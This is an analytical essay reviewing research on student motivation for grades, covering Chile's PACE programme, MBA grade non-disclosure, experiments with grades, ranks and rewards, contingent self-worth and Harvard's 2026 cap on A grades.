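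Effort and test scores fell among students throughout the class, and no group clearly improved. This is surprising because, if students had known where they ranked, those safely in the top 15% might have relaxed, but those just below the cutoff should have worked harder to reach it.

Students' beliefs help to explain this. In the comparison schools, 43% of students thought they were in the top 15%. They knew their own averages quite well but underestimated everyone else's. Chilean grades run from 1 to 7, and students on average guessed that it took 5.8 to be in the top 15%, when it took about 6.2. A student with an average of 6.0 would therefore have thought she was in the top 15% when she was well short of it. Students also expected to score 0.6 of a standard deviation higher on the entrance exam than they did.

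Students who believed they were well above the PACE cut-off reduced their effort most. Tincani and colleagues looked at students who thought they were above the cut-off but didn't expect an especially high entrance exam score. PACE seemed to raise effort slightly among those who thought they were right at the cut-off, though that estimate is imprecise. For each grade point that students believed they were above it, the effect of PACE on effort fell by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. A student who believed she was a full point above the cut-off would have reduced her effort by about 0.17 of a standard deviation.

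This is the best evidence in any of the three countries that students work for a college place. Effort fell most among students who thought they no longer needed it, which a general dislike of school would not explain. However, the researchers asked students about their beliefs after PACE had begun, so the programme might have changed those beliefs. Their checks suggest that this is unlikely to account for the pattern.

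Students in PACE schools don't seem to have moved their effort from subjects on the entrance exam to other subjects. If they had, their grades in the other subjects should have risen, but those grades fell very slightly. Their grades in exam subjects fell by about 0.15 of a standard deviation, though this fall isn't statistically significant once the researchers allow for testing several outcomes. Students could still have spent less time studying and more on friends, work or their families.

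The place was not secure in this experiment, because it depended on grades that students had yet to earn, but many students believed it was. Their belief is enough to show that the credential mattered to them, since people act on what they believe. But because the place could still be lost, a confident student who kept working may have done so partly to protect her rank.

### Measuring the fall against what remains

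Students who believed they had a college place waiting for them mostly kept working. In the Chilean comparison schools, students studied for an average of 4.2 hours a week. If PACE reduced study time by the same fraction of a standard deviation as it reduced the effort index, students studied about 15 minutes less a week, or 6%. If only the 43% who thought they were in the top 15% cut back, each of them studied about 34 minutes less, a drop of less than a seventh from the average. These estimates are rough because the index covers more than hours of study.

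The other six-sevenths can't be assumed to come entirely from love of learning or of grades. In the effort model, a completely safe place removes *c*, the value of the credential, and leaves *t* + *l*, the value of the grade itself and of learning. If some of *c* survives, the remaining effort includes it. Suppose a student with *c* = 5, *t* = 2 and *l* = 1 starts with 8 units of effort. If a scholarship preserves 1 unit of *c* after she gets her place, her effort drops to 4. An observer can then infer only that *t* + *l* is at most 4, though it is actually 3. The drop of 4 also understates the full value of the credential, which is 5.

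The bound fails if effort also becomes more burdensome after the offer, because the remaining effort may then understate *t* + *l*. Evidence from senioritis is especially vulnerable to this error, because spring, boredom and friends with free evenings all make studying more burdensome at about the same time. The Chilean experiment is less vulnerable, since both groups of schools went through the same school year and PACE made little difference to what students could do with their evenings.

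Some of the remaining effort in Chile came from students' mistaken hopes of getting the credential. Many with little chance of passing the entrance exam still prepared for it. Tincani and colleagues built a mathematical model of students' choices and used it to simulate what would happen if everyone had accurate beliefs. In the simulation, students in both groups of schools worked less, because they no longer overestimated the effect of effort on their chances of ordinary admission, or how likely they were to stay in college. PACE itself no longer reduced effort. These results depend on the model's assumptions.

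Students who have a place also have a practical reason to keep learning, because they will need the knowledge at university. *Unconditional offers data analysis update* estimates that entering an English university with an unconditional offer made students 0.65 percentage points less likely to continue after their first year, which Ofqual puts at about a 10% rise in the dropout rate. Weaker preparation may be the cause, but students may also have accepted courses that suited them badly. In Chile, only 59% of students from the comparison schools who entered a selective college were still enrolled or had graduated after five years. Tincani and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the link between effort at school and staying in college is causal. Yet half of the students were certain they would graduate if they got in, and they didn't seem to think working at school would make much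 difference. For these students, preparation for college probably explains little of the remaining effort. A student in England with a place to read chemistry may see more clearly how schoolwork will help at university, and revise for that reason alone.

Other people also give students reasons to work. One applicant told UCAS that an offer of this kind had made them determined to get the best grades "so I wouldn't let the university down". Such a student works harder after the offer than one who only wants the credential, but not because they value grades for themselves. Parents may expect good results too, and schools make students attend lessons and do homework whether or not they have a place.

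Students who still work after securing a college place do so for reasons ranging from scholarships to a sense of obligation, so the value they place on the grade itself can explain at most part of their effort. To find out how much it explains, researchers would need to compare graded and ungraded students whose places are equally secure.

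## Do students still work for grades that have no outside use?

At many leading business schools, MBA (master's in business) students get grades that employers don't see. This is close to the most informative of the four situations in the table at the beginning, in which the student gets a grade and nothing depends on it.

Researchers can study grades that have no outside use in two ways. One is to remove the consequences from a grade that used to count, which measures the value of the credential. Business schools have provided this comparison. The other is to add a grade to a test that never counted, which measures the value of the grade itself. Experiments on schoolchildren have done something like this.

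### Why MBA students vote to hide their grades

American law forbids schools to give a student's grades to employers without her permission. MBA students can therefore vote to keep their grades to themselves, a norm known as grade non-disclosure. Gottlieb and Smetters explain in *Grade Non-Disclosure* (2011) that any student may legally break the norm, but few do, and employers usually don't ask. At Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, about 95% of students vote for it each year, although many faculty members openly oppose it.

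According to Poets&Quants' *Cornell Johnson Joins Grade Non-Disclosure Ranks* (2018), some business schools with grade non-disclosure policies forbid students to reveal grades until an employer has hired them, some leave the choice to the student, and most forbid recruiters to ask. Wharton adopted its policy in 1994 and Cornell in 2018.

Students at some top MBA programmes have voted for grade non-disclosure, a policy of not sharing their grades with employers. This seems odd for people who worked hard to get into a famous school. Freakonomics' *Why Do Only Top MBA Programs Practice Grade Non-Disclosure?* counts some form of the policy at 9 of the 15 most selective programmes, and at none of those ranked from 20 to 50.

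Gottlieb and Smetters explain both facts with a model in which employers who can't see grades pay everyone from a school the same wage, equal to the graduates' average output. Suppose a selective school has five students who would produce 10, 11, 12, 15 and 22 without studying. Studying raises each student's output by 3 but takes effort equivalent to a loss of 2. If grades are visible, all five study and end up with 11, 12, 13, 16 and 23 after subtracting the effort. If grades are hidden, studying doesn't raise anyone's pay, so nobody studies and everyone gets the average, 14. Three of the five are better off with hidden grades, so the majority votes to hide them.

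At a less selective school, the five students might produce 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Hiding grades would give each of them 10, while visible grades would give them 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13. Only the weakest student gains from hidden grades, so the school keeps them visible. The first school is different because a few exceptional students pull its average well above the median. Gottlieb and Smetters show that, with realistic wage distributions, this gap tends to grow as schools become more selective.

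They also explain why future doctors, lawyers and accountants rarely hide their grades. These students have to pass a professional exam, and studying for it makes it easier to do well in their courses. Good grades therefore take little extra work, so these students gain less by hiding them.

The vote is weak evidence of whether students value grades for themselves, because a student who loves getting As can support non-disclosure and still get them. The model doesn't settle the question either. It sets effort under hidden grades to zero for convenience, but Gottlieb and Smetters note that students may study to some extent without any outside incentive, and that remaining effort is what matters for this question.

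### What happens to their work

At Wharton, the time students spent on academic work fell by 22% in the first four years of the school's grade non-disclosure policy, according to a magazine report that Gottlieb and Smetters cite. That figure has no comparison group, so other changes during those years may explain some of the drop. In *Making the Grade (But Not Disclosing It)*, Floyd, Tomar and Lee (2024) compared students under such a policy with similar students who were not, and estimated that it reduced effort in a given course by about 4.9%. This is better evidence of the policy's effect, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

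Students also seem to have spent their time differently. *Grade nondisclosure*, a post by the admissions consultancy ApplyPoint, reports that students covered by the policy took harder classes and did more outside class. A student who works 5% less in any given course but chooses harder ones may therefore study for nearly as many hours as before. Gottlieb and Smetters were sceptical that hiding grades encourages students to take harder courses, because the courses that Wharton students asked to skip didn't change when the policy began. But that is only indirect evidence about which courses they took instead.

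The move to harder classes is evidence about students' motives. A student who wants any A for its own sake has the same reason to avoid a hard course whether or not employers will see the grade. So students who took harder courses only because their grades were hidden had presumably been avoiding them to protect their careers, as McAfee would have avoided calculus at Wellesley. Students who stayed in easy courses may have wanted the As or just preferred those courses.

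Grades had mattered to employers. Floyd and colleagues found that, under the policy, students with high GPAs had less of an advantage in getting jobs at the most desirable firms. Poets&Quants' *New Study Explores the Role of Grades in MBA Recruiting* (2022) reports that graduates were also 7.7% less likely to stay in their first jobs for more than a year and 12.8% less likely to stay for more than two. These shorter stays suggest that employers chose worse when they had less information, rather than that hidden grades helped students discover what they were good at and find jobs that suited them.

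A fall of 4.9% looks small if grades were worth so much, and even that may overstate how much students had been working for the credential. Students could still impress employers in other ways, such as running a student club, and these become a better use of their time when employers won't see their grades. Floyd and colleagues' model allows students to shift effort into such activities, so some of the fall may come from the new appeal of those activities.

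### The uses that survive

An error in the other direction is probably more serious, because hidden grades still have uses. Schools can legally publish awards for exceptional performance, and most schools with a non-disclosure norm give some kind of honours. At the University of Chicago's business school, students compete for teaching assistant positions, which others take as a sign of excellent grades. Wharton dismisses students who finish in the bottom tenth in too many courses, under a rule the faculty passed in response to non-disclosure.

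The norm also applies only to employers, and at some schools it ends once an employer hires the student. A graduate who later applies for a doctorate will probably have to send her transcript. These uses preserve part of *c*, so we can't attribute the remaining 95% of effort to a love of grades.

Students in the middle of the class have the least at stake, since they expect neither honours nor dismissal. While Harvard had a grade non-disclosure policy, many of its MBA students saw themselves in this position and decided they didn't need to work as hard, according to a former co-president of their student association. Students who valued grades for the credentials would behave this way, though he was describing a general impression.

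A business student whose grades are not disclosed to employers may keep working because she has paid a lot to learn about finance, or because she doesn't want to look unprepared in front of her classmates. Evidence from schools with non-disclosure can't show whether the grade adds to her motivation, because these schools have no ungraded students to compare her with.

### Adding a grade to a test that doesn't count

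In *Grades and Rank*, Jalava, Joensen and Pellas (2014) compared graded and ungraded students. They gave a ten-minute mathematics test to 1,045 sixth-graders, about twelve years old, in 47 Stockholm classes. The pupils didn't know about the test beforehand, so any difference in results had to come from effort during the test.

Within each class, the researchers randomly divided the pupils into five groups by printing different instructions at the top of the test. All the pupils read that they could get up to 22 points, and the first group read nothing more. The second group read that they would also get a grade from A to F, with the points required for each. The third group read that they would get an A if they were among the top three in the class. The fourth group was offered a certificate for 18 points or more, the same score required for a B in the second group. The fifth group was offered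 a prize, which turned out to be a refillable pencil, for being in the top three.

Over the whole sample, the estimated gains from the rewards ranged from 0.08 to 0.13 of a standard deviation, all too small to distinguish from chance. But the researchers tested some classes in April, near the end of the school year, and others in late August and early September, when a new set of pupils had just started sixth grade. The average scores in the two periods look quite different.

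| What pupils expected | April (378 pupils) | August–September (667 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| **Only a number of points** | 13.5 | 13.4 |
| **A grade from A to F** | 14.6 | 13.5 |
| **An A for the top three** | 15.5 | 13.0 |
| **A certificate for 18 points** | 15.3 | 13.1 |
| **A prize for the top three** | 15.7 | 13.2 |

In April, the A for the top three raised scores by 0.42 of a standard deviation, the certificate by 0.36 and the prize by 0.45. The ordinary grades raised them by 0.21, which wasn't statistically significant. None of these rewards raised scores at the start of the school year.

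Jalava and colleagues think the difference is due to skill. A reward encourages pupils who could get it by trying harder, but those who see no chance may give up. The September pupils hadn't yet learned some of the material, so more of them would have seen no chance of a reward. In support of this, the three rewards other than A–F grades had larger effects on pupils who had spent more weeks on sixth-grade mathematics. At the start of the year, pupils who could earn a reward were also 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to score in the bottom tenth.

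The April control group gives some reason for caution. These pupils had studied mathematics for nearly a year longer than those tested in September, yet without a reward they scored almost the same. They may have known more and not bothered to show it, as Jalava and colleagues' account implies. Or the 76 pupils in this group may have been weaker than the others by chance. In that case all three significant effects are too large, because the researchers measured each of them against this group.

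The result for ordinary grades is even less certain. Its margin of error runs from slightly below zero to about 0.55 of a standard deviation, so the letters may have had no effect or as large an effect as the prize. If their effect was smaller, that would count against the idea that pupils want grades for themselves. Only three pupils in a class could win the prize, while nearly every pupil had a higher letter within reach on the A–F scale, so on the account based on skill, the letters should have encouraged the most pupils.

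These pupils may have been a poor test of the idea for two reasons. Sweden had only just brought back grades for sixth-graders, in 2012, so a letter meant less to them than it would to an American student with years of report cards. And pupils in the control group knew that the test had points, so they may have expected to find out their score anyway, in which case the letter would add only a label.

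Practical motives may also have contributed to the effects that did appear. The researchers ran the test in front of the teacher and explained its purpose only afterwards. A pupil who read that she could earn an A might reasonably have thought the A would help her mathematics grade.

In April, boys responded only to the two rewards for being in the top three, which raised their scores by about half a standard deviation. Girls responded to those rewards and to the certificate. A–F grades also made girls about 25 percentage points more likely to score above the median, but didn't clearly raise their average score. The researchers suggest that boys care more about how they compare with others and girls more about how others react to them. With only 31 to 46 pupils of each sex in each group, and so many comparisons, some of these differences could easily be due to chance.

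An American team, Levitt, List, Neckermann and Sadoff (2012), tested trophies as rewards. According to Jalava and colleagues, the experiment covered about 6,500 primary and high school pupils and gave some of them a reward for improving on an earlier test score. A trophy raised primary school pupils' results as much as a payment of 10 to 20 dollars did, but it had little effect on older students. Boys responded more than girls to the rewards in general, and delayed rewards had no effect.

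The younger children worked for the trophy, although it had no more outside use than a grade on a practice test. But a child who wanted a trophy to keep should have been nearly as keen to get it a few weeks later. The children seem to have wanted the pleasure of winning it on the day, or they may just have been impatient.

### Results that only the student knows

A pupil may also want a trophy for status, because she can show it to people and gain their respect. In that case she values it for what it brings her, even if no college or employer ever hears of it.

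The Swedish experiment doesn't exclude this motive. Pupils didn't know what the others' instructions said, but the researchers handed out the rewards in the classroom, so classmates could see who got one. Pupils whose classmates were mostly new to them responded less to the rewards for the top three, by 0.35 to 0.48 of a standard deviation, but this difference appeared only among girls. Jalava and colleagues attribute it to girls being unable to judge their chances when they don't know the competition. Standing out among strangers may also be less appealing than standing out among friends.

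To remove status, researchers need to give people a result they can't show to anyone. Tran and Zeckhauser (2012) tried this in *Rank as an inherent incentive*, with 124 students on an English course at the Foreign Trade University in Hanoi. Every two weeks, the students could take a practice test, and all learned their scores by phone. One of the three groups learned only its scores. The table shows what each group learned and how it did on the TOEIC, an international English test taken at the end of the course.

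| What students learned about practice tests | Average final score | Worldwide percentile |
|---|---|---|
| **Their score** | 604 | 49.5 |
| **Their score and, privately, their rank among the 124** | 656 | 59.5 |
| **The same, with ranks also on a noticeboard and website** | 680 | 64.0 |

Learning their rank privately raised students' final scores by about 50 points, after adjusting for their first test, sex and class. Making the rank public added about 22 more points, but this increase could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that private ranking had about 70% of the effect of public ranking. Students with private ranks also reported studying 6 hours a week, 1.3 hours more than those without ranks.

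Students who scored higher on the first test gained more from a private rank, by about 22 points for every additional 100 points on that test. Making ranks public seemed to favour weaker students, which would make sense if they feared losing face, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only 27 men in the experiment, Tran and Zeckhauser could say little about differences between men and women.

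The students with private ranks could still have told their friends. The researchers made this less rewarding by never giving them anything in writing, and a student who announced her rank risked seeming boastful. Most said in casual conversation that they hadn't shared it. Status therefore can't easily explain the whole 50 points, but that estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from about 15 to 85 points. The true margin may be wider, because the calculation uses only twelve combinations of class and group.

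A more serious difficulty is that the final test had an outside use, since students could show the certificate to employers and English led to well-paid jobs in Vietnam. Everybody in the experiment had that reason to study, so it doesn't by itself explain the difference between the groups. It would explain part of the difference if the ranks made students more anxious about jobs. A student might worry more on hearing that she was 90th out of 124 than on hearing a score.

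Tran and Zeckhauser reply that the students already knew the scores employers would look at, and that the group made up only about 1% of the business graduates entering Hanoi's job market that year. A student who thought carefully about her prospects would have learned little from her rank. Students don't always think so carefully, but information is still unlikely to explain most of the effect.

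The Hanoi experiment is therefore the best evidence so far that students work for a result with no outside use. However, they were working for a rank. The control group also got scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much effort the scores themselves produced. A student can want to beat her classmates without caring about marks themselves, perhaps because it makes her feel capable.

Not everyone seems to want a rank. Tran and Zeckhauser describe two experiments by Barankay in which ranks made people work less well. In one, online workers were less willing to take on a task if they would be ranked on it, and ranked workers were less likely to come back. In the other, furniture salespeople sold less after learning how their pay ranked, and the men accounted for the whole drop. *Invoking Social Comparison to Improve Performance by Ranking Employees* reports that ranks improved performance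 among people who were sufficiently willing to take risks. These findings suggest that people want a high rank and may prefer no rank to a low one. The Hanoi students had been admitted to an elite university, so they may have had more reason than most to expect a high rank.

### Novelty or a lasting value

Students may also respond to a new reward because it is new. One pupil might put in 2 extra units of effort on the first test that offers a certificate, with the extra effort halving on each later test, while a classmate puts in 1 extra unit every time. On the first test the classmate seems to care half as much, even though only the classmate has anything like a lasting wish for certificates. By the fourth test the first pupil puts in only a quarter of a unit, and the classmate puts in four times as much.

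The Swedish pupils took a single ten-minute test, with strangers in the room and, for some, a mystery prize, so their results can't distinguish between these two pupils. Older students hardly responded in the trophy experiment, which may be a sign that such rewards wear out, but they may just have found trophies childish.

Novelty is a weaker objection to the Hanoi result. Students there could receive a new rank every two weeks for a semester, and the gain showed up on a test four months after the first. If the ranks had excited them only once or twice, they probably wouldn't have finished so far ahead. Scores on the practice tests might have shown whether the gap between the groups grew or shrank from one test to the next. But Tran and Zeckhauser couldn't use these scores, because students could skip practice tests and those who took them may have differed from those who didn't.

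MBA students have lived with hidden grades for longer, usually two years, but they arrive after many years in which grades counted, so some of their remaining effort may be habit. If so, their effort should fall from the first year to the second, after allowing for differences in courses and time spent looking for jobs.

Of these studies, only the Swedish experiment tested letter grades, and that test lasted ten minutes. A more direct test would give two groups of students the same private scores on practice work for a whole year, and give one group letter grades as well. Teachers, parents and employers would not see either group's results. If the students with letter grades were still working harder in the last month, neither novelty nor the need for feedback would explain it.

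## When does a grade become a measure of self-worth?

The students in Hanoi who worked harder for a private rank couldn't easily show it to anyone, so they probably worked for what they could learn from it about themselves. Psychologists say people have contingent self-worth if their self-esteem, or judgement of their own worth, rises and falls with success in a particular area of life. For some students that area is school. In the effort model, their motive would be part of *t*, the value of the grade itself.

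### Staking self-esteem on school

The idea goes back to the psychologist William James, who wrote in 1890 that each person's self-esteem has a usual level but rises after successes and falls after failures. As Crocker and Park (2011) explain, he thought that only some successes and failures affect a given person, because people choose what they "back" themselves to be. A student who backs herself as a chemist may not mind a poor mark in French. Crocker and Park (2003) argue that the usual level depends on what happens to people more than James claimed. If so, years of good or bad grades might shift it.

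James's idea did badly in early tests. Marsh (1995) found that school results were no more closely tied to self-esteem among students who thought the subject was important than among those who didn't. Crocker and Park answer that importance is the wrong thing to measure. A student may think chemistry is important because colleges look at it, because her parents care about it or because it interests her, and still not feel like a worse person for failing it. Marsh also looked at students' usual level of self-esteem, whereas James was writing about its rises and falls.

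Crocker and her colleagues developed a questionnaire, the Contingencies of Self-Worth Scale, to ask students about self-worth directly. It covers seven areas that matter to college students, including appearance, other people's approval, virtue and God's love. Two others, academic competence and competition, are closely related to grades. The most representative statement for academic competence is "I feel better about myself when I know I'm doing well academically," and for competition it is "Doing better than others gives me a sense of self-respect." Students' answers were fairly stable over eight and a half months, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.89, so they reflect more than a passing mood.

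People may be wrong about what affects their self-esteem. Leary and colleagues (2003) found that students who said approval didn't matter to their self-esteem reacted to it much as other students did. Park and Crocker (2008) repeated the test with the new questionnaire and had the students actually meet. After a conversation, some students received negative feedback, supposedly from their partner, on how likeable they were. Among these students, those who had said their self-worth depended on approval had lower self-esteem afterwards. Among students who got no feedback, the questionnaire answers made no difference to self-esteem. The questionnaire therefore seems to measure a real sensitivity, at least for approval.

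The academic statement doesn't mention grades, though. A student could agree with it because understanding a difficult proof makes her feel better about herself, whatever mark she gets.

### Good days and bad days

Crocker, Sommers and Luhtanen (2002) followed college seniors who were applying to graduate school. Twice a week from mid-February to mid-April, and on any day they heard from a programme, the students filled in an online version of the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale that asked how they felt that day. The scale's statements, listed in Maricopa Community Colleges' *The Self*, include "I certainly feel useless at times" and "All in all, I am inclined to think that I am a failure." They concern a person's overall worth and don't mention studying.

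The more students staked their self-esteem on academic competence, the more it rose on days a programme accepted them and fell on days one rejected them. The researchers also measured eight other sources of self-worth, such as appearance and power, and none affected how students responded to both acceptance and rejection. So the students who reacted most weren't simply people with generally fragile self-esteem.

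Among the students whose self-worth depended most on academic competence, rejections lowered self-esteem much more than acceptances raised it. If a rejection lowers a student's self-esteem by 2 points and an acceptance raises it by half a point, she needs four acceptances to make up for one rejection. She may then put much of her effort into trying not to feel worthless.

Crocker and Wolfe (2001), who proposed the theory behind the questionnaire, expected people to avoid situations in which they might fail at something they had staked their self-worth on. This prediction helps to separate self-worth from a love of grades. Suppose a college lets students take a hard course pass/fail, and nothing outside the college depends on the result. A student who wants As for their own sake would choose a letter grade, because otherwise she can't get an A. A student who fears that a C would reflect badly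 on her might well choose pass/fail, even if she works harder than anyone when she has to take a letter grade.

News from graduate schools is rare and important, so Crocker, Karpinski and colleagues also studied ordinary grades in *When grades determine self-worth* (2003). They asked 122 men and women majoring in engineering or psychology to report online the grades they received on exams and papers, along with their self-esteem that day. Self-esteem rose on days with good grades and fell on days with bad ones. Bad grades hurt students more if they based their self-esteem on academic competence, and hurt women in engineering most. Crocker and Park report that good grades did little for these women's self-esteem, and suggest that women who succeed in a male field may expect a hostile reaction. Good grades raised self-esteem most among women in psychology and men in engineering who based much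 of their self-esteem on their studies.

These studies are good evidence that grades affect how students judge themselves, but in both, the results also had practical consequences. A rejection can end a career plan, and a bad exam lowers a GPA, so a student who feels like a failure that evening may be upset about her career prospects. The questionnaire only partly rules this out, since a student who needs As for medical school might also agree that she feels better about herself when she is doing well. Researchers could get a clearer answer by collecting the same daily reports during students' first semester at Wellesley, when letter grades stay off the transcript. If a bad grade lowered their self-esteem just as much then, the loss of a credential wouldn't be the reason.

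### Proving ability and learning

Psychologists distinguish performance goals, such as showing ability or outdoing others, from mastery goals, which are about learning. According to Crocker and Park, people usually want to prove themselves, rather than learn or improve, in the areas on which they stake their self-worth. They first noticed this in the study of graduate school applicants, who were asked what getting in would mean for them or about them. The applicants whose self-worth depended most on academic competence all scored at least 6 out of 7 on that part of the questionnaire, against a mean of 5.45. One of them wrote that admission to a really good school "would show me that I am one of the best students" in a still more select group.

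This applicant may also have wanted a career in research, but she was writing about what a letter of admission would prove to her. Many people would have seen her only as someone pursuing a credential.

Trying to prove oneself can get in the way of learning. Crocker and Park (2004) argued that people who do this focus on boosting or protecting their self-esteem in the moment, at the expense of goals that matter more to them in the long run. A student who is lost in a seminar may keep quiet because asking a question would reveal her confusion. She may still study long hours, since Crocker and Wolfe's theory predicts that people try harder in areas on which they base their self-worth. Liu, Scherfling and Corpus expected students with contingent self-worth to work increasingly out of guilt and shame, which would make them much like the girl who studies biology to live up to her family's standards.

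Studies of achievement goals found that wanting a good grade is associated with both the goal of learning and the goal of proving oneself. A student who wants to learn may use the grade to check whether she has, and one who wants to prove herself may use it as proof.

None of these questionnaires would identify the retired accountant who wanted an A in Latin for no further reason. He would score low on contingent self-worth and performance goals, and his mastery-goal score wouldn't explain why he wanted the A. A questionnaire that divided students into those who care about grades and those who care about learning would show that he cares about grades, but it would group him with a classmate who needs the A for law school.

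### Ten minutes for a better score

*Sweets, Sex, or Self-Esteem* (Bushman, Moeller and Crocker, 2011) compared how much students value a boost to their self-esteem with how much they value other pleasures. In the first of two studies, 130 students at the University of Michigan thought about their favourite food, their favourite sexual activity and an experience that would build their self-esteem, such as getting a good grade or a compliment. They rated from 1 to 5 how pleasant each would be and how much they wanted it. In the second study, 152 students also rated receiving a paycheck, seeing their best friend and drinking alcohol.

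Self-esteem boosts ranked highest in both studies, though Live Science's *College Students Value Self-Esteem Over Sex* reports that this was true of men, while women rated them about the same as money and friends.

Bushman and colleagues later wrote that students "would rather" have a boost to their self-esteem than any of the other pleasures, but the students rated each pleasure separately and never had to choose between them. Someone might give a compliment a 5 and a paycheck a 4 and still take $500 over a compliment. Some students may also have hesitated to tell a researcher how much they wanted sex or alcohol. And because the study grouped good grades with compliments, we can't tell from the ratings how much students value grades alone.

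The result also held only in part when the researchers surveyed American adults. Bushman, Moeller and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating the Link Between Liking Versus Wanting Self-Esteem and Depression*, asked 867 people aged 18 to 90 about the same six rewards, with praise as the example of a self-esteem boost. They valued the boosts more than sex or alcohol, but only about as much as food, money and friends. The researchers suggest that many of these adults were short of money, unlike the Michigan students, who came from relatively wealthy families. Younger people valued self-esteem boosts slightly more than older people did.

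The first student study also tested whether students would give up time for a boost to their self-esteem. The students took a test that supposedly measured their intellectual ability, which Jarrett (2010), in *Better than sex!*, describes as a simple verbal intelligence test. The researchers then told them that if they waited another ten minutes, they could have it rescored by a new method that usually gave higher results. Students who had reported wanting self-esteem boosts more, relative to how much they liked them, were more likely to wait.

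No college or employer would see the new score, so these students weren't waiting for a credential. It's also hard to see how they could have been waiting for better evidence of their ability, since their answers stayed the same and a method that usually gives higher results would have raised other people's scores too. Some may have assumed that a new method must be more accurate. Otherwise, they were waiting for a pleasant feeling or a higher number, like a student who is happy with an A that the registrar recorded by mistake.

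This finding is only a correlation between ratings and waiting, so we should be careful about how much we read into it. Perhaps the students who stayed were more curious, or had nothing else to do. The researchers could have offered some students a marking method that usually gives higher scores, and others one that gives different scores but not higher ones on average. If more students waited for the first, that would show they wanted a better score and weren't just curious about how else someone might mark the test.

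The researchers asked about both wanting and liking because addicts may crave a drug they no longer much enjoy. The students liked everything more than they wanted it, but the gap was smallest for self-esteem boosts. Bushman said in Ohio State University's *Young People Say Sex, Paychecks Come In Second To Self-Esteem* (2011) that the students weren't addicted to self-esteem, but were closer to being addicted to it than to anything else in the study. The scale may have produced some of this pattern, because liking can't go above 5 and the reward with the highest ratings therefore has the least room for a gap.

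Comparing how much people want a reward with how much they like it doesn't reliably show whether they value it as a means. Most people want a paycheck for what it buys, and it was the only reward the adults wanted more than they liked. If students saw good grades the same way, we might expect them to want grades more than they enjoy getting them. The students enjoyed self-esteem boosts more than they wanted them, which would suggest that the boosts are pleasant in their own right, but they also liked paychecks more than they wanted them.

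### How people remember old grades

People also seem to adjust their past grades in memory. In *Accuracy and Distortion in Memory for High School Grades*, Bahrick, Hall and Berger (1996) compared 3,220 high school grades recalled by 99 college students with the actual grades. The students correctly recalled 89% of their As but only 29% of their Ds, and most of their mistakes were in their favour.

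Bahrick, Hall and Da Costa (2008), in *Fifty Years of Memory of College Grades*, tested 276 alumni 1 to 54 years after they graduated. The alumni correctly recalled 3,025 of 3,967 college grades, or 76%. When they gave a wrong grade, it was too high 81% of the time. The distortion appeared soon after graduation and then stayed about the same, although alumni left out more grades as the years passed.

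A 70-year-old has no practical use for a better grade in a course from her youth, so misremembering it as higher might show how much it still means to her. But people can make the same mistake without any wish to flatter themselves. Suppose a woman earned 30 As and 10 Bs, and has forgotten six of the As and four of the Bs. If she sensibly guesses an A for each, she gets six right, and all four mistakes are in her favour. This would also explain why Bahrick and colleagues found more distortion among better students.

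They agree that people fill gaps in memory with their general impression of how they did, but think that people also prefer to believe whatever is more pleasant. Their evidence is that distortion was greater for the courses people had enjoyed most. Guessing could also explain this, because people tend to assume they did well in courses they liked. At most, then, the memories show that a good grade is pleasant to look back on, not that anyone worked for it for that reason.

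### Objections to Harvard's limit on As

Harvard's decision to limit A grades from autumn 2027 gave students a reason to say what they would lose. The faculty approved the limit by 458 votes to 201, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*. Up to 24 students in a lecture course of 100 will be able to get an A, and up to 6 in a seminar of 10. CBS News' *Harvard will cap number of A grades awarded* reports that A-minuses are not limited, so many of the students who lose an A will presumably get an A-minus.

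Many of the reported objections are about credentials. Times Higher Education's *Harvard to tackle grade inflation with cap on A's* (2026) reports that students worried about their GPAs and their prospects after college. Global News describes an earlier case at Princeton, which limited grades in the A range to 35% in 2004 and gave up the policy ten years later, after critics said it put students at a disadvantage in applying for jobs and graduate school.

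The effect on a GPA would often be small. An A-minus usually counts as 3.7, so a student who gets A-minuses instead of As in 8 of her 32 courses would lose 0.075 points from her GPA. That could matter if an employer has a strict cutoff or compares her with applicants from colleges without a limit. If the loss upsets her far more than it could affect her chances, she may care about more than her prospects, or she may be overestimating the damage.

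Other objections are harder to classify. Particle News, a news aggregator, lists warnings that the limit could increase competition and stress and make students less willing to work together. A student who refuses to share her notes may be protecting her chances at law school, or may not be able to stand coming second. Stress can likewise come from worrying about a career or about finding out that one isn't exceptional. Harvard's student handbook defines an A as work of "extraordinary distinction". *FAS Faculty Meeting (March 3, 2026)* (Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, 2026) quotes a supporter, Schieber, who expected the limit to reduce straight As to about 35% of grades. An A-minus would then be a good grade for most purposes, but a student who has always thought of herself as extraordinary might still take it badly.

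None of these objections is plainly about self-worth, but that is weak evidence that self-worth played no part, because students have a reason to leave it out. A fear of feeling ordinary probably won't persuade a faculty committee the way harm to job prospects might.

Making A grades scarcer may also make them do more for the self-esteem of students who still get them. In *If I do well I feel on top of the world*, Gilmour, Hendry and Wilson (2022) interviewed eight psychology students at a Scottish university about achievement and self-esteem, and comparison with other students was one of the two main themes. A student who measures herself against her classmates learns little from an A that most of them also got. Some of the strongest students might therefore welcome a limit on A grades because it would help their self-worth, and others because it would help employers pick them out.

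Students' views of the policy in a few years may be more informative than the objections so far. Another supporter, Holland, told the same faculty meeting that a cap would let Harvard explain its grading to employers. If employers and graduate schools learn that an A-minus from Harvard is a good result, students should have less reason to worry about their credentials, but those who see an A-minus as a reflection on themselves would have as much reason to object as before. Harvard plans to review the limit after three years and could ask students about both concerns then.

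### An end, a means or part of self-worth

Suppose a student wants an A that no college or employer will ever see, because it would prove that she is capable. She might want it as a way to feel good about herself, as part of what she thinks makes her worthwhile, or simply for its own sake.

The rescoring experiment fits the view that a grade is a means to an end. If students give up ten minutes to get a score from a more generous method, they seem to want the feeling that a high score brings. Scientific American's *Self-Esteem Can Be an Ego Trap* describes self-worth as the "ultimate goal" of people who chase it, so their grades would be a way to reach it. On this view, a grade is much like a compliment, and Bushman and colleagues put the two in the same category.

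But the applicant to graduate school doesn't sound as if she is describing a way to get a feeling. She wrote that getting in would mean she was "still a part of the academic elite". To her, admission may be part of what it is to belong to the elite. Similarly, a runner trains to become champion, but winning the final is what makes her one. A student may likewise think that getting As is part of being worthwhile.

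This view is more convincing for some students than for others. If a student values herself for being clever, an A is only evidence that she is, and she would be just as clever without it. But if she values herself for being a straight-A student, she can't be one without the As. Even then, the As are part of what she thinks gives her worth, not part of her self-esteem, which is her judgement of that worth.

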